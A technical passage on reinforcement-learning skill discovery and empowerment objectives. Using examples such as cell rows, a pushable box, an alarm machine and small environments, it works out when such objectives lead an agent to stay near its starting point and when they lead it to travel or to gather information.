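An invented example shows that much of an optimal skill set can stay near the agent's starting point. An agent starts at the closed end of an endless row of cells and can step either way or stand still. Each optimal skill takes the agent to one cell and keeps it there. Each skill is about 0.77 times as probable as the one that stops a cell nearer the start if the discount factor is 0.9, and about 0.95 times as probable if it is 0.99.

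| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of never moving | 22.6% | 4.5% |
| Probability of stopping 1 to 9 cells away | 69.7% | 32.7% |
| Probability of stopping 10 or more cells away | 7.7% | 62.8% |
| Average distance | 3.4 cells | 21 cells |
| Mutual information | 1.72 bits | 4.18 bits |

In both columns, staying put is the most likely skill. Its divergence from the average occupancy is exactly the same as that of the skill that walks to the hundredth cell. Space and labels are not scarce here. Distance counts against a skill because walking to a far cell means spending time in cells that other skills also use, and because discounting reduces the value of arriving late. Skills reach farther when the horizon is longer.

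### Empowerment and keeping options open

Skill discovery grew partly out of research on empowerment, which gives an agent a different reason to move. Klyubin and colleagues define it as

max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

where A is a sequence of n actions chosen in advance and S′ is the sensor reading after the last of them. It measures how many different futures the agent could bring about and perceive.

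They took inspiration from how high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money gives a person more options, and having many possible moves helps in Othello. They proposed that creatures without a more specific aim would do well to seek situations with more options, or, in their words, "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They hypothesized that this might help organisms survive and evolve.

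According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning with skills, VIC replaced the fixed action sequences of empowerment with skills. The DIAYN paper describes its objective as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills. But a skill learner improves what it can do from a given starting state, while an empowerment seeker looks for a state where its empowerment is higher. The 2013 review *Empowerment* points out that such an agent works out how it could affect the world without having to produce those effects.

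In an empty grid, maximizing empowerment gives the agent no reason to go anywhere, because an agent that looks five steps ahead has an empowerment of log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, in every cell. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. When the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can't sense the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box lowers empowerment slightly by blocking paths.

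The box also affects an agent's empowerment only when it is within range. If an agent looks five steps ahead and is more than five cells from the box, its empowerment is the same as it would be without the box. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) later noted in *Keep Your Options Open* that empowerment in a uniform grid grows only logarithmically with the number of steps ahead, but jumps when a manipulable object comes within range. An agent with a short horizon could therefore stay where it is even if a room full of useful objects is just out of range.

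Even when the agent moves, it may soon stop. In a maze, empowerment tends to be highest in cells with short routes to the rest of the maze, so an agent in a dead end should head for a better-connected cell and stay there. Klyubin and colleagues also tested a cart with a pole hinged on top. At every step the controller looked ten actions ahead and pushed the cart in whichever direction gave the higher empowerment. It balanced the pole upright because a fallen pole can't be moved, though nobody had set balancing as a goal. The controller had to act constantly to balance the pole, but those actions kept it close to one position.

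An agent can also raise its empowerment without travelling, by changing its body. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, published in 2005 by the same researchers, considers a creature living in total darkness. If its eyes are a burden, evolution guided by empowerment would remove them. But if the creature can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, evolution would keep both the eyes and the ability to flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Like a static pose, the flash is something the agent can control and perceive, which is all the measure requires.

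The choice of what to sense also matters in newer versions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the designer select which parts of the state count, and adds sensor noise to keep the total finite. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts the whole trajectory instead of the final state and lets actions respond to what happens along the way. In the empty grid, five steps would then give 11.6 bits, since each of the 3,125 action sequences produces a different trajectory. Many of these trajectories double back, so an agent can create a lot of information without ending up far from where it began.

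### Learning about the world without travelling through it

Viteri and colleagues judge how well a policy explores by the evidence it gathers. In their setup, the agent does not know which of several possible worlds it is in, and each world responds differently to its actions. One policy explores at least as well as another if its record of actions and observations is enough to simulate the other policy's record. The simulation must work in every possible world, to any desired accuracy, though it may need a longer record.

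The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the machine's display off. Play keeps the display on and lets the agent's buttons affect the digits it shows. Inspection gives strictly better evidence. The display follows a known rule, so an agent that inspected can simulate what it would have seen in play mode. An agent that chose play can't work out what inspection would have revealed, because after any period of silence the alarm might still ring later.

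Empowerment favours play over inspection. Viteri and colleagues calculate it for a fixed number of actions and the single observation that follows them. It is one bit when that observation comes from an active display, because the agent can control the digit, and zero when it comes from the alarm or a blank display. Every policy that maximises long-run average or discounted empowerment therefore skips inspection, however many actions the calculation covers. The agent keeps control of the digit but gives up the only available way to learn the answer. The proof doesn't cover versions of empowerment that use the whole sequence of observations.

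Their result for DIAYN uses an environment with five states, two skills and three actions. The revealing action reads an unknown bit and takes the agent to one of two states, depending on the bit's value. The other two actions reveal nothing, and each leads to its own state. After any of the three actions, the agent stays where it is. In this environment, optimal skills take the revealing action at most half the time.

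DIAYN's objective reaches its maximum only if the final state identifies the skill. The two skills then can't both read the bit, because in any given world they would end up in the same state. At most one can, and each skill runs half the time, so the agent reads the bit at most half the time. Reading it less often, or never, can be just as good. DIAYN's bonus for random actions doesn't change this, because the agent can act completely at random after its first move.

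This failure is less serious for an agent that runs its skills repeatedly in the same world. If one skill always reads the bit, the agent will learn the bit the first time it runs that skill. Viteri and colleagues, however, judge a single run with one randomly drawn skill. Repetition also doesn't help with the equally good sets in which neither skill reads the bit.

Neither example shows that an agent will stay near where it starts. The alarm machine has no places to travel to, and in the five-state environment every other state is one step from the start. A third example separates learning from coverage more directly. From the start, one action leads to one of two states, depending on an unknown bit, and another leads to one of the same two states at random. An agent rewarded for spreading its visits evenly over the states always chooses the random action. This gives it the best coverage,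 averaged over runs, but it learns nothing about the bit. An agent can also learn without going anywhere, as it does by inspecting in the alarm example.

What an agent learns can still lead it to move later. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has, and shows that believed control rises as the agent explores and its beliefs become more accurate. For example, an agent that doesn't yet know that a box will move would calculate no benefit from approaching it.

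### When an agent has a reason to go further

Mutual information can create outward pressure, but it does so only in combination with other features of the agent and its environment.

| Feature | Encourages travel | Removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of labels | Larger than the number of recognisable outcomes nearby | A short list, or a reward that levels off early |
| What the discriminator receives | Position only | Joint angles or anything else the agent can vary on the spot |
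| Horizon | Long enough for distant outcomes to count | Short, or heavily discounted |
| Training | Practice just beyond the current range, or an exploration bonus | Low rewards in unfamiliar states |
| Surroundings, for an empowerment seeker | More options within its horizon | Equal options everywhere, or a good position already reached |

These features interact. The agents in Four Rooms had plenty of labels and a discriminator that received only position, but they also needed an exploration bonus. In *Hierarchical Empowerment*, the set of goals grew, only positions counted as outcomes, and the ants practiced at the edge of their range.

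Static skills in one algorithm therefore don't show that agents trained on related objectives will stay in place. Even under DIAYN, Park and colleagues' ant travelled instead of holding poses once they changed the inputs to the discriminator and the policy, and other researchers' half cheetahs ran.

When a mutual-information objective rewards poses and travel equally, even a weak additional incentive determines which is better. Sixteen recognisable poses and sixteen recognisable ways of walking both earn log 16, or about 2.77 nats per step. If a task adds 0.01 per step for moving, the walking skills become the better solution. Training may still settle on poses if walking is hard to learn, but an agent with a task could travel widely even though the mutual-information part of its reward never favoured travel.
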